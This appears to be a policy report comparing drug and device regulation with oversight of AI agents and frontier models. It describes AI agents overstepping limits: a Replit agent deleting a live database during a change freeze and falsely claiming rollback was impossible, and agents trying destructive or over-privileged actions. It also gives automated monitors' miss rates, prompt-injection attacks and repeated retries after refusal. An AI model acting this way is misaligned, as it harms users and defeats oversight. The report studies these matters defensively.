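The calculation assumes that doctors and patients can tell within four years whether a drug works. This is often hard, because many patients get better without treatment. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug for back pain will see most patients recover and may keep prescribing it for decades. Steady sales could therefore mean that buyers were right about the drug or that they never discovered their mistake. Reason, a libertarian magazine that admired Peltzman's work, expected defenders of the law to question whether consumers could judge a drug's effectiveness.

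Peltzman had some evidence that buyers did learn, since the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13 percent of their market share each year. But the reviews also suggest that the amendments worked as Congress intended. Peltzman classed 8 of the 80 earlier drugs as ineffective or unproven, and only 2 of the 94 later ones. These numbers are small, and he excluded from most of his analysis combinations of existing drugs, many of which the reviewers criticised.

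Thalidomide may have caused part of the fall in new drugs by making companies and doctors more cautious, whatever Congress did. Peltzman therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had its own thalidomide victims. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, the United States got 46 percent of the new drugs it would otherwise have had. Peltzman's own method gives 34 percent for the same years. He argued that the British comparison understates the effect of the amendments, because British companies gave up on some drugs that would have been too expensive to get approved in America.

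The dollar figures are less certain than the fall in the number of new drugs. A different way of weighting the data reduced the estimated loss of surplus by about a third. The 1973 article also leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study, where he weighed the value of preventing another thalidomide against the losses from two more years of testing.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good, partly by comparing approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one illness, doctors may prescribe it for others without proof that it works for them. Critics of the FDA see off-label prescribing as a market that works without a test of effectiveness. But doctors who prescribe off-label still rely on what the company learned about safety and dosage while seeking approval for the first use, so the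 comparison cannot show how they would manage if drugs needed no approval at all.

### What happened when review became faster

Approval delays a drug while the company tests it and again while the agency reads the results. In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the second delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged companies a fee for each application and set deadlines for the FDA to act. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of this fall to the law, with most of the effect coming by 1997.

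Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They found that companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much companies could charge while their patents lasted. They equated the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion with saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

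Those years are a dollar value converted at $100,000 per year of life, not a count of how much longer patients lived. The total includes the companies' extra profits. At the same rate, consumers alone gained the equivalent of 70,000 to 200,000 years.

Philipson and colleagues compared this with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawn drug to the faster reviews and did not subtract the benefits to patients whom those drugs had helped. Philipson and Sun estimated the same kind of loss at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion at most. The result seems to favor faster approval strongly, but it depends on knowing how many people the withdrawn drugs had harmed.

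### Vioxx

One of those drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis that the FDA approved in 1999. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because Merck's trial of about 2,600 patients had found that it increased the risk of heart attacks compared with a placebo. The extra risk became clear only after 18 months of treatment. An earlier trial, published in 2000, had found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and Vioxx stayed on the market for another four years.

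Philipson and colleagues' upper bound included 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a figure they took from reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA. Such reports miss most cases, particularly when the harm is a common illness. When an elderly patient has a heart attack, for example, the doctor has little reason to suspect an arthritis pill.

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared patients in a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44 percent of these were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues counted 16.2 years of life lost per death, which would put the total loss at 630,000 to 1 million years. Vioxx alone would have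 done more harm than the total benefit that the 2008 study credited to faster review.

That comparison blames the law for too much. The FDA might well have approved Vioxx under the old timetable, since a slower reading of the same results would not have revealed a risk that appeared only in longer trials. Suppose instead that faster review brought the drug to market seven months sooner, about two-thirds of the overall fall in approval times, and that Merck would have withdrawn it on the same date either way. The law would then be responsible for seven of the 64 months Vioxx was on sale, and so for about a ninth of the harm, or 70,000 to 110,000 years of life lost. This rough estimate exceeds the supposed upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together and is about as large as the lower estimates of what consumers gained. The law may still have been worthwhile, but by much less than the original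 figures suggest.

Graham's estimate is uncertain because it applies results from one health plan to the whole country. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Even if the true number were a quarter of his lower figure, it would still be about seven times the number in the 2008 study.

Requiring longer trials could have prevented much of this harm, and patients would have lost fairly little by waiting, because other painkillers were available. Patients would lose far more from a two-year delay to the first treatment for a deadly disease. The best length of testing therefore depends partly on what patients can use in the meantime.

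Liability was a weak substitute for finding the risk early. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, or $35,000 to $55,000 for each serious heart attack in Graham's estimate. Patients also had the same difficulty proving the cause as the polluting factory's neighbours. Those on the usual dose of Vioxx had about 1.5 times the heart attack risk of patients on a similar drug, so Vioxx caused only about a third of their heart attacks. A court could have rejected every one of their claims because each heart attack was more likely to have had another cause.

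### Testing stents in America and Europe

Coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open, allow a more direct comparison of different amounts of testing. Europe required less evidence than the United States, so new stents reached European patients earlier. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate how much testing is worthwhile. Their data include the price each hospital paid for each stent and how many it used each month.

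Doctors who are unsure about a new stent use it cautiously and change their minds as they see results. If tests have already shown how good it is, they have less to learn after it goes on sale. Researchers can therefore use hospitals' choices to infer how much doctors learned from the tests. Unlike Peltzman, who assumed that buyers knew a drug's value after four years, Grennan and Town estimated the speed of learning. They found patterns consistent with doctors learning something valuable from the stricter American tests, and then built a model of the market to work out how much testing would be best.

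An invented example shows why a moderate amount of testing is best. Suppose a new stent is equally likely to either prevent 20 serious complications a month or cause 20 extra ones, and that a better model will replace it in 40 months. The regulator approves it if the test result is good. Longer tests are more accurate but leave less time to use the stent.

| Months of testing | Chance the result is right | Average complications prevented per month on sale | Months on sale | Total prevented |
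|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 70% | 4 | 34 | 136 |
| 12 | 85% | 7 | 28 | 196 |
| 24 | 90% | 8 | 16 | 128 |

A 12-month test is the best of these options. Six months of testing would let too many bad stents through, and 24 months would improve accuracy only slightly while keeping good stents from patients for another year. If the better model were due in 120 months, the 24-month test would be best, because patients would benefit from the extra accuracy for much longer.

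Without any test, the average benefit is zero, so a cautious doctor would not use the stent at all. An earlier version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* similarly concluded that the risk would shut down the market if nobody had information from required tests. This is an important qualification to the argument for letting products on sale and learning from experience, because people can learn that way only if somebody is willing to use them first.

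Grennan and Town could not distinguish the American policy from the best policy in their model. They found that the European Union would have gained from more testing, and estimated in an earlier version of the paper that the gain could be 20 percent of the total benefit to buyers and sellers. They also found that better monitoring after release could increase the benefit in both systems. In the example, monitoring that identified bad stents a year after their release would raise the total benefit from 196 to 220 under the 12-month test, without further delaying patients' access to any good stent.

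The result for the United States is less precise than it may sound, since two policies can be indistinguishable in the data and still differ moderately in either direction. Grennan and Town, like Peltzman, inferred benefits from buyers' choices, so a risk that doctors never noticed would not affect their figures. Vioxx shows how large such a risk can be. Grennan and Town's work is still the best evidence here on how much testing to require, because they could observe the same kind of product under two sets of rules. The EU has since moved in the direction they recommended. A regulation that took effect in 2021 requires more clinical evidence for medical devices.

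### The people whom regulators do not see

Many critics of drug regulation believe that officials are too cautious because they can expect newspaper headlines and hearings in Congress if they approve a drug that kills people, but will rarely hear from anyone who needed a good drug they delayed. Milton Friedman made this argument in a Newsweek column in January 1973.

Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 5,000 of the 500,000 deaths from heart disease in a year. A year's delay in approving it would lead to 5,000 avoidable deaths, but the other 99 percent of people who die that year would have died even with the drug. No family can know that theirs was one of the avoidable deaths, so none has a reason to blame the regulator. By contrast, the limb defects that thalidomide caused are otherwise very rare, so doctors need to see only a few affected babies to suspect a common cause.

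But the tens of thousands of people Vioxx harmed before Merck withdrew it were also hard to identify, because heart attacks are common among older people. The public therefore notices wrong approvals mainly when the harm is unusual or follows quickly. Officials who fear criticism may be too strict about unusual side effects and too lenient about drugs that slightly raise the risk of a common disease.

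People waiting for a drug can also make themselves visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. They knew that they were ill and which drugs they wanted. Nobody can demonstrate for a drug that a company decided not to develop. If Peltzman's estimate is right, most of the drugs that the 1962 amendments prevented were of this kind.

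There is less evidence that this pressure makes regulators too cautious overall. Peltzman found that hospitals were slow to adopt drugs introduced just before the amendments. One year after introduction, those drugs made up 5.6 percent of sales in their markets within hospitals and 14 percent outside hospitals. Three years after introduction, the figures were 11.8 and 13.6 percent. He suggested that large institutions might fear publicity, since one bad decision affects many patients, but he also thought their committees might simply be slow.

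The stent study gives no sign that American regulators demanded far too much evidence. The fall in approval times after 1992 came with fees as well as deadlines, so a lack of staff may have caused part of the earlier delay. Deadlines can also push officials to approve a drug they still have doubts about. A high threshold is right when a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal, so strictness alone would not prove bias.

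### Liability can block useful products too

Companies also abandon useful products because they fear lawsuits. In the 1980s Vitek, a Texan company, made jaw implants using material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, which could still pay. DuPont's legal costs far exceeded what it had earned from selling the small amount of material. Several large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants.

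It makes sense for a supplier to withdraw in this situation. Suppose it earns $10,000 a year from selling a polymer for heart valves and faces a 1 percent chance each year of spending $20 million on lawsuits. Its expected legal cost is $200,000 a year, 20 times its profit, even if the polymer is safe and it wins every case. Patients may value the valves at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the supplier receives almost none of that. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, mistaken lawsuits drive out firms that collect only a small part of the benefit they create.

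Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how innovation changed when the suppliers' liability risk rose. They compared implants with technologies that the lawsuits had not affected, to account for general changes in the rate of invention. They found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The lawsuits therefore harmed implant makers and patients much more than the suppliers being sued.

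Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects most suppliers of implant materials from such suits but leaves the implant's manufacturer liable. This remedy is narrower than removing liability for the whole product, but a patient whose manufacturer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, may have nobody left to sue.

A broader study of medical devices found a smaller effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading device companies with the new products those companies introduced. After a lawsuit, the sued company and others making the same type of device became less likely to introduce new products of that type. They did not slow their introduction of other types of device or apply for fewer patents.

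Some of this decline may be desirable. Galasso and Luo also found that litigation seems to lead companies to develop safer devices, as liability is supposed to do. Companies may have given up useful devices, dangerous ones or both, and a count of new products doesn't show which. Peltzman's count of new drugs has the same limitation, so he had to estimate their value separately.

Regulation also affected how often people sued. Litigation changed substantially when the public got more information about device failures, and when federal law overrode state law, a form of preemption. Reports to a regulator can therefore help patients bring claims, and preemption can stop those claims from reaching a jury.

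### Which findings apply beyond medicine

Any approval system can lose useful products that nobody submits for review, so an authority that counts only its refusals will underestimate the losses its rules cause. The user-fee law also suggests that an authority with a queue of applications can, at little expense, hire more reviewers and decide sooner without accepting weaker evidence. As with implants, a small supplier to any product that could do great damage may stop supplying it long before the company that earns the profits stops selling it.

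The estimates of how much testing is best are harder to apply elsewhere because they rely on controlled trials. Medical researchers can give a drug to a thousand patients, withhold it from a thousand similar ones and compare the results. The drug will be the same next year, and a harmful drug usually hurts people one at a time, which leaves a chance to withdraw it. A power station or a merger has no such comparison group. A frontier AI model may change within months, and tests on its early users may reveal little about the risk of a rare but very large accident. The extra delay from a longer test has no benefit if the test does not make the decision more accurate.

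Peltzman, Philipson and colleagues, and Grennan and Town all valued benefits by what people bought and what they paid. This works tolerably well for medicines because the patient who benefits also bears most of the risk. If a product endangered strangers, buyers would not pay less for it because of that danger, so the estimate would include a large loss from delay but leave out the harm that the delay prevented.

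## Approving each action of an AI agent or reviewing it afterwards

The FDA can spend more than a year on one drug application, but a person supervising an AI agent may face hundreds of approval requests a day. Most are for small actions, such as running a command or changing a line in a file. The software around the agent can either wait for the person's permission before each action or let the agent continue while the person watches, inspects the results and undoes mistakes.

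Most of the evidence concerns agents that write code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of almost a million agent actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering.

### A test for a single action

The test derived here is original to this report. It extends the reviewer's threshold for approving a proposal to cases where somebody can catch the action later and undo part of the harm. The table gives example values for an invented office agent.

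| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Share of actions that are harmful | 1% |
| *h* | Loss from a harmful action | varies |
| *a* | Share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops beforehand | 70% |
| *c* | Share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches afterwards | 90% |
| *u* | Share of the harm that people can undo once they catch it | varies |
| *k* | Extra cost of reviewing before instead of after | $1 |
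| *d* | Loss from making a good action wait | $2 |
| *f* | Share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses | 1% |
| *b* | Value of a good action | $50 |

The example sets *c* above *a* because mistakes are often easier to see once they have had an effect, for instance when a program stops working.

Under prior approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *a* of the harmful actions. Every good action has to wait, and the reviewer refuses some of them. The expected cost of each action is therefore

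*m(1 − a)h + k + (1 − m)(d + f·b)*

Under later review, the agent acts at once. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the harmful actions and undoes a share *u* of their harm, which leaves an expected cost of

*m(1 − c·u)h*

Approval first is better when its cost is lower, which means that

*m·h·(a − c·u) > k + (1 − m)(d + f·b)*

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents, and the right side is what approval costs.

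Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Approval stops seven of the harmful actions and costs $3,475, made up of $1,000 for the extra reviewing, $1,980 for the waiting and $495 for the good actions refused. Later review catches nine. If people can undo 90 percent of the harm from those nine, the benefit equals that of stopping 8.1 harmful actions. Later review is then better however large the harm, because it removes more of it and costs less.

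If people can undo only 10 percent of the harm, later review recovers the equivalent of 0.9 harmful actions. Approval prevents the equivalent of 6.1 more, so it is worth $3,475 once each harmful action does more than about $570 of damage. The break-even point for *u* is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or about 78 percent, above which approval is never worthwhile with these figures.

The $570 threshold depends heavily on the other values. If one action in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, it would rise to about $5,700. It also rises if the agent often has to wait for someone who is away. An agent left to work overnight may stop at its first request until morning. If such delays made the average wait cost $50, approval would be worthwhile only for harms above about $8,400.

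### Whether people read the requests

The example assumes that a reviewer stops 70 percent of harmful actions, no matter how many requests came before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

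A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. The careful reviewer in the example would approve 98.3 percent of requests, because nearly all of them are harmless. The important measure is how many harmful requests reviewers approve, which a company cannot learn from the approval rate alone.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

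At 13.6 percent, the threshold for mostly irreversible harm rises from $570 to about $7,600. At 5 percent, later review is always better, even though it can repair only a tenth of the damage. People who click without reading spend less time on each request, so these figures overstate the cost of approval, but approval that takes no time gives almost no protection.

The experiment probably understates how well reviewers perform. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, while a programmer who could lose customer records has more reason to read the command. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval in its product. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent occurred among testers in the same study under the same conditions, so having nothing to lose does not explain it.

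Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and many of these rules let nearly anything through.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action.

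The interruptions only partly support that view. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow or doing too much. An experienced user may interrupt often to get better code and still miss a dangerous command. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more guidance, and that code is unusually easy to test. Checking a legal contract drafted by an agent may take as much expertise as drafting it.

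### A program that gives permission

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a form of prior approval in March in which another AI model, rather than a person, decides whether each action may go ahead. The model takes little time to review an action and does not get tired. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August.

Under this method, how an action is checked depends on what it could damage. The agent can read files freely. It can also edit files within its project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review or reverse the changes. Most other actions go to the automated reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer that a dangerous command is safe.

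The reviewer first makes a quick decision, then reasons at length only about actions that the quick check would block. This reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, in a sample of 10,000. But it also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6 percent for the quick check alone. Usually the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite a colleague's history.

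Suppose an automated check with those error rates, which stops 83 percent of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of good ones, costs one cent and causes no noticeable delay. Checking first is then worthwhile for harms above about $28 if people can undo a tenth of the damage, and above about $1,000 if they can undo nine-tenths. Both thresholds are probably too high, because an agent that is wrongly refused usually finds another way to do the task. The case against approval in the first example therefore depended mostly on the cost of using a person to check.

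In the experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Having a tired tester review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent. But Anthropic says that someone who reads every command closely may lose some safety by switching to automated review, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

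Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated reviewer. This comparison is less useful than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

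### When harmful actions come together

The test treats each action separately, but an agent that misunderstands its task may get every action wrong. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds of $50 in each run, and each refund has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The errors might be spread out, with about 10 in every run, or one run in 100 might consist entirely of refunds to people who were owed nothing. The average loss is the same, but the bad run costs $50,000 at once, which could close a small shop.

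Harm concentrated in bad runs is also easier to catch early. A reviewer who approves only the first five refunds, and has a 70 percent chance of spotting each mistake, will stop 99.8 percent of the bad runs. The five checks cost about $17, compared with $3,475 for approving all 1,000 refunds. The calculation assumes that the chances of spotting each mistake are independent, so it fails if the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding. It also fails if the agent starts making mistakes only after the checks have ended.

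Approving a plan before the work begins uses the same idea. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of these rejections are about taste rather than danger, but people evidently do read plans. A person who approves a plan can also see what the steps add up to, whereas a single command may look harmless on its own.

A single action can also do as much damage as many. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer blocked the commands. If the jobs had stopped without saving their progress, a later review could not have recovered the lost computing time.

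Outsiders can also cause harmful actions to cluster by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An attacker will choose instructions that look routine to the reviewer, so the share of harmful actions caught in ordinary work is a poor guide to the share that would be caught during an attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested Claude Code's reviewer with invented attacks. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

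An agent whose action is refused may try another way. If the reviewer misses 17 percent of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. Similar attempts are probably not independent, since a reviewer that recognises one will usually recognise the next. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

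### Review at a company where output doubled

Later review has a problem similar to approval fatigue. The example assumes that a reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions afterwards, but that rate falls to zero if nobody does the review, as happened for weeks after the breach of the Medicare portal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

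Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of them. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
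| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful reading, and the extra pull requests went to automated reviewers or were approved quickly.

This kind of review comes after the agent has written the code but before the code reaches customers, so it is both a later review of the agent's work and a prior approval of the release. Approving each action and reviewing it afterwards both depend on people's limited attention. If a person looks at only 68 percent of actions and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones among them, *c* falls to 61 percent. With nine-tenths of the harm reversible, approving each action would then be better for harms above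 about $2,300, whereas before it was never better. But a company that cannot find time to review work afterwards is unlikely to find time to approve every step, so *a* would fall as well.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a company could have few reversals either because its code is good or because people have stopped looking for faults.

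The setting favored AI, because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects. Evidence from publicly shared code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects used in AI research and found that people continued to review about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. They typically reviewed changes with such traces about 8 percentage points less often, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, human review fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

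### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

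His instruction looked like prior approval, but nothing enforced it. The agent could delete the database whether or not he had agreed. For approval to work, the software has to hold the command back until the person approves it. A written instruction to the agent at best lowers the chance of a harmful action.

The agent then produced a message saying that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, according to a post of his quoted by LatestLY. Most of the harm was therefore reversible, but it would have been permanent if he had believed the message. A user should be able to see which earlier versions exist without relying on the agent that caused the damage. The agent also produced an explanation that it had "panicked", but a model's later account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

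Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company responded mostly by limiting damage and improving recovery. It began separating the database that the agent works on from the one that customers use, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers now move changes into the live database by hand. A person therefore approves that step, while the agent can work, and make mistakes, on its own database without asking.

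### Designing for undo and limited damage

Patil and colleagues had proposed a general version of this approach a year earlier, in *GoEX* (2024). They contrasted checking a language model's actions in advance with "post-facto" validation, in which the user sees what an action did and then decides whether to keep it. Predicting a command's effect by reading it takes skill, but most people can recognise a wrong result. Their proposed system relied on undo and, for actions that cannot be undone, on "damage confinement", which limits the possible loss.

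Undoing an agent's action requires a complete copy of the earlier state, saved before the agent acts. Programmers have kept old versions of code for decades, but an agent that builds an application often changes the database as well. Neon, a database company, warns that restoring only the code can leave an application that no longer matches its data, so it recommends saving a snapshot of the database every time the agent changes the application. Replit's *Data recovery* tells users that restoring the database does not restore the code, so they must return both to the same moment.

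The chance to undo also expires. Replit's customers can restore a live database to an earlier moment within the last 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others. If an agent corrupts some records and the owner notices on the tenth day, *u* could be high for a customer with the 28-day limit and close to zero for one on the cheaper 7-day plan. Replit now also offers daily backups that do not depend on this period. Restoring the whole database also discards anything entered since the earlier moment, unless someone copies those entries back.

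An agent working on a person's own computer may run without such a service. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files in the same month. After a deletion like this, the user depends on whatever copies exist elsewhere.

Other designs reduce the harm that an action can do. If the agent can spend at most $500 on one payment, the loss is below the $570 at which approval becomes worthwhile in the example. Total spending needs a limit too, or the agent could make 100 bad payments of $500. An agent that only needs to read billing records should not have permission to change them. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent that needed to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full control of the account, and the automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

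A short delay can make an irreversible action reversible. An email program might hold each of the agent's messages for ten minutes and send it unless the user cancels. Like a merger notice, the delay gives a reviewer time to intervene without requiring the agent to get permission. If the user caught enough mistakes in time to raise *u* from zero to 50 percent, the threshold for approving each message would rise from about $500 to about $1,400.

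### Typical actions, by how much people can undo

The table sorts common actions by *u* and gives the level of harm above which it is better to have a person approve the action first. The values of *u* are rough judgements for illustration, and the other values are the same as in the first example.

| Action | *u* | What limits undoing it | Approval better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has saved versions | 0.95 | Someone may already have used the bad version | Never |
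| Deleting data that has a recent backup | 0.8 | Entries since the backup, or a late discovery | Never |
| Making a payment | 0.5 | The recipient may refuse to return it | $1,390 |
| Publishing a document | 0.2 | Readers may have kept copies | $670 |
| Sending an email | 0.1 | The recipient has read it | $570 |
| Deleting data that has no backup | 0 | Nothing remains to restore | $500 |

The same delete command can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether a copy exists. Payments vary almost as much, because a supplier who is overpaid will usually return the money but a fraudster will not.

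The thresholds for the last three rows are close together, so when *u* is low, a company can use a rough estimate of it but needs to know how much damage the action could do. A meeting reminder can go out without approval even though nobody can unsend it, while an email that contains customers' medical records should wait for a person to approve it. Estimates of *u* matter more as *u* approaches the break-even point, and at 70 percent the threshold is almost $5,000.

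Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its sample as irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, few actions may need a person's approval. A person who approved only the irreversible ones would see about eight requests in every 1,000 actions, which might be few enough to read carefully all day. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did afterwards, so the true share may be different. Agents may also take more irreversible actions as they move from programming into sales and finance.

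Kai, an engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, lets the agent run without asking for approval when it writes his own code. When it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself.

### Who decides when to ask

Liability cannot deter an agent the way it deters a person, because the agent has no money to lose. A lawsuit affects the developer that designs the agent and the business that uses it, and they can respond by changing its permissions, backups and approval rules.

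A business will make the right choices only if it expects to pay for the harm. Suppose each mistaken email an agent sends would cause a stranger $2,000 of damage, and people can undo a tenth of it. Approval is worthwhile because the damage exceeds the $570 threshold. But if victims successfully sue only one time in five, the business expects to pay only $400 per mistake, so it lets the agent send emails without asking. A company that could pay no more than $400 would do the same even if every victim sued.

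The case for a legal requirement is strongest for irreversible actions that harm outsiders, whereas a business already has a reason to back up its own database. Lawmakers could require spending limits, saved copies or a delay before messages go out, instead of making a person approve every action. An inspector could check for any of these more easily than for whether an employee reads each request before approving it.

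## Who may stop the release of a frontier AI model

A business that uses an AI agent can limit what the agent may do, but only the developer decides whether the model behind it goes on sale. At the start of December 2026, no American official had a general power to overrule that decision. Members of Congress and one AI company had proposed such powers. The proposals differ mainly in how early an official could act and on how much evidence.

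Most of these bills will have to start again within weeks, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president can still veto their bills, and the administration would rather rely on liability.

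| Rule or proposal | When it acts | Who decides | What somebody must show | Who bears the delay | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Before release, if the developer agrees | The developer | Nothing | Only developers who volunteer | In force |
| American AI Security Act | Before release or a substantial change | National Security Agency (NSA) | That the developer has followed the NSA's recommendations | Developer and users, for up to 60 days | In House committees |
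| Anthropic's draft bill | When danger is near | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | The public, until the judge rules | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits throughout; emergency orders when danger is near | The Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Developer and users, once the Secretary acts | In the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
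| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | Department of Homeland Security | That a serious incident has happened | The public before the order, developer and users after it | In House committee |
| CLAIM Act | After harm | A court | That a developer or operator is responsible for an agent's hacking | The victim, until payment | Draft published in October |
| EU Product Liability Directive | After harm | A national court | A defect that caused the harm | The victim, until payment | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December |
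| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure before release and after incidents | The developer; officials check its claims | That the developer has published a safety plan and follows it | Almost nobody | Passed |

### Review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can therefore decline to take part. The administration fears that large-scale regulation would weaken American companies against Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

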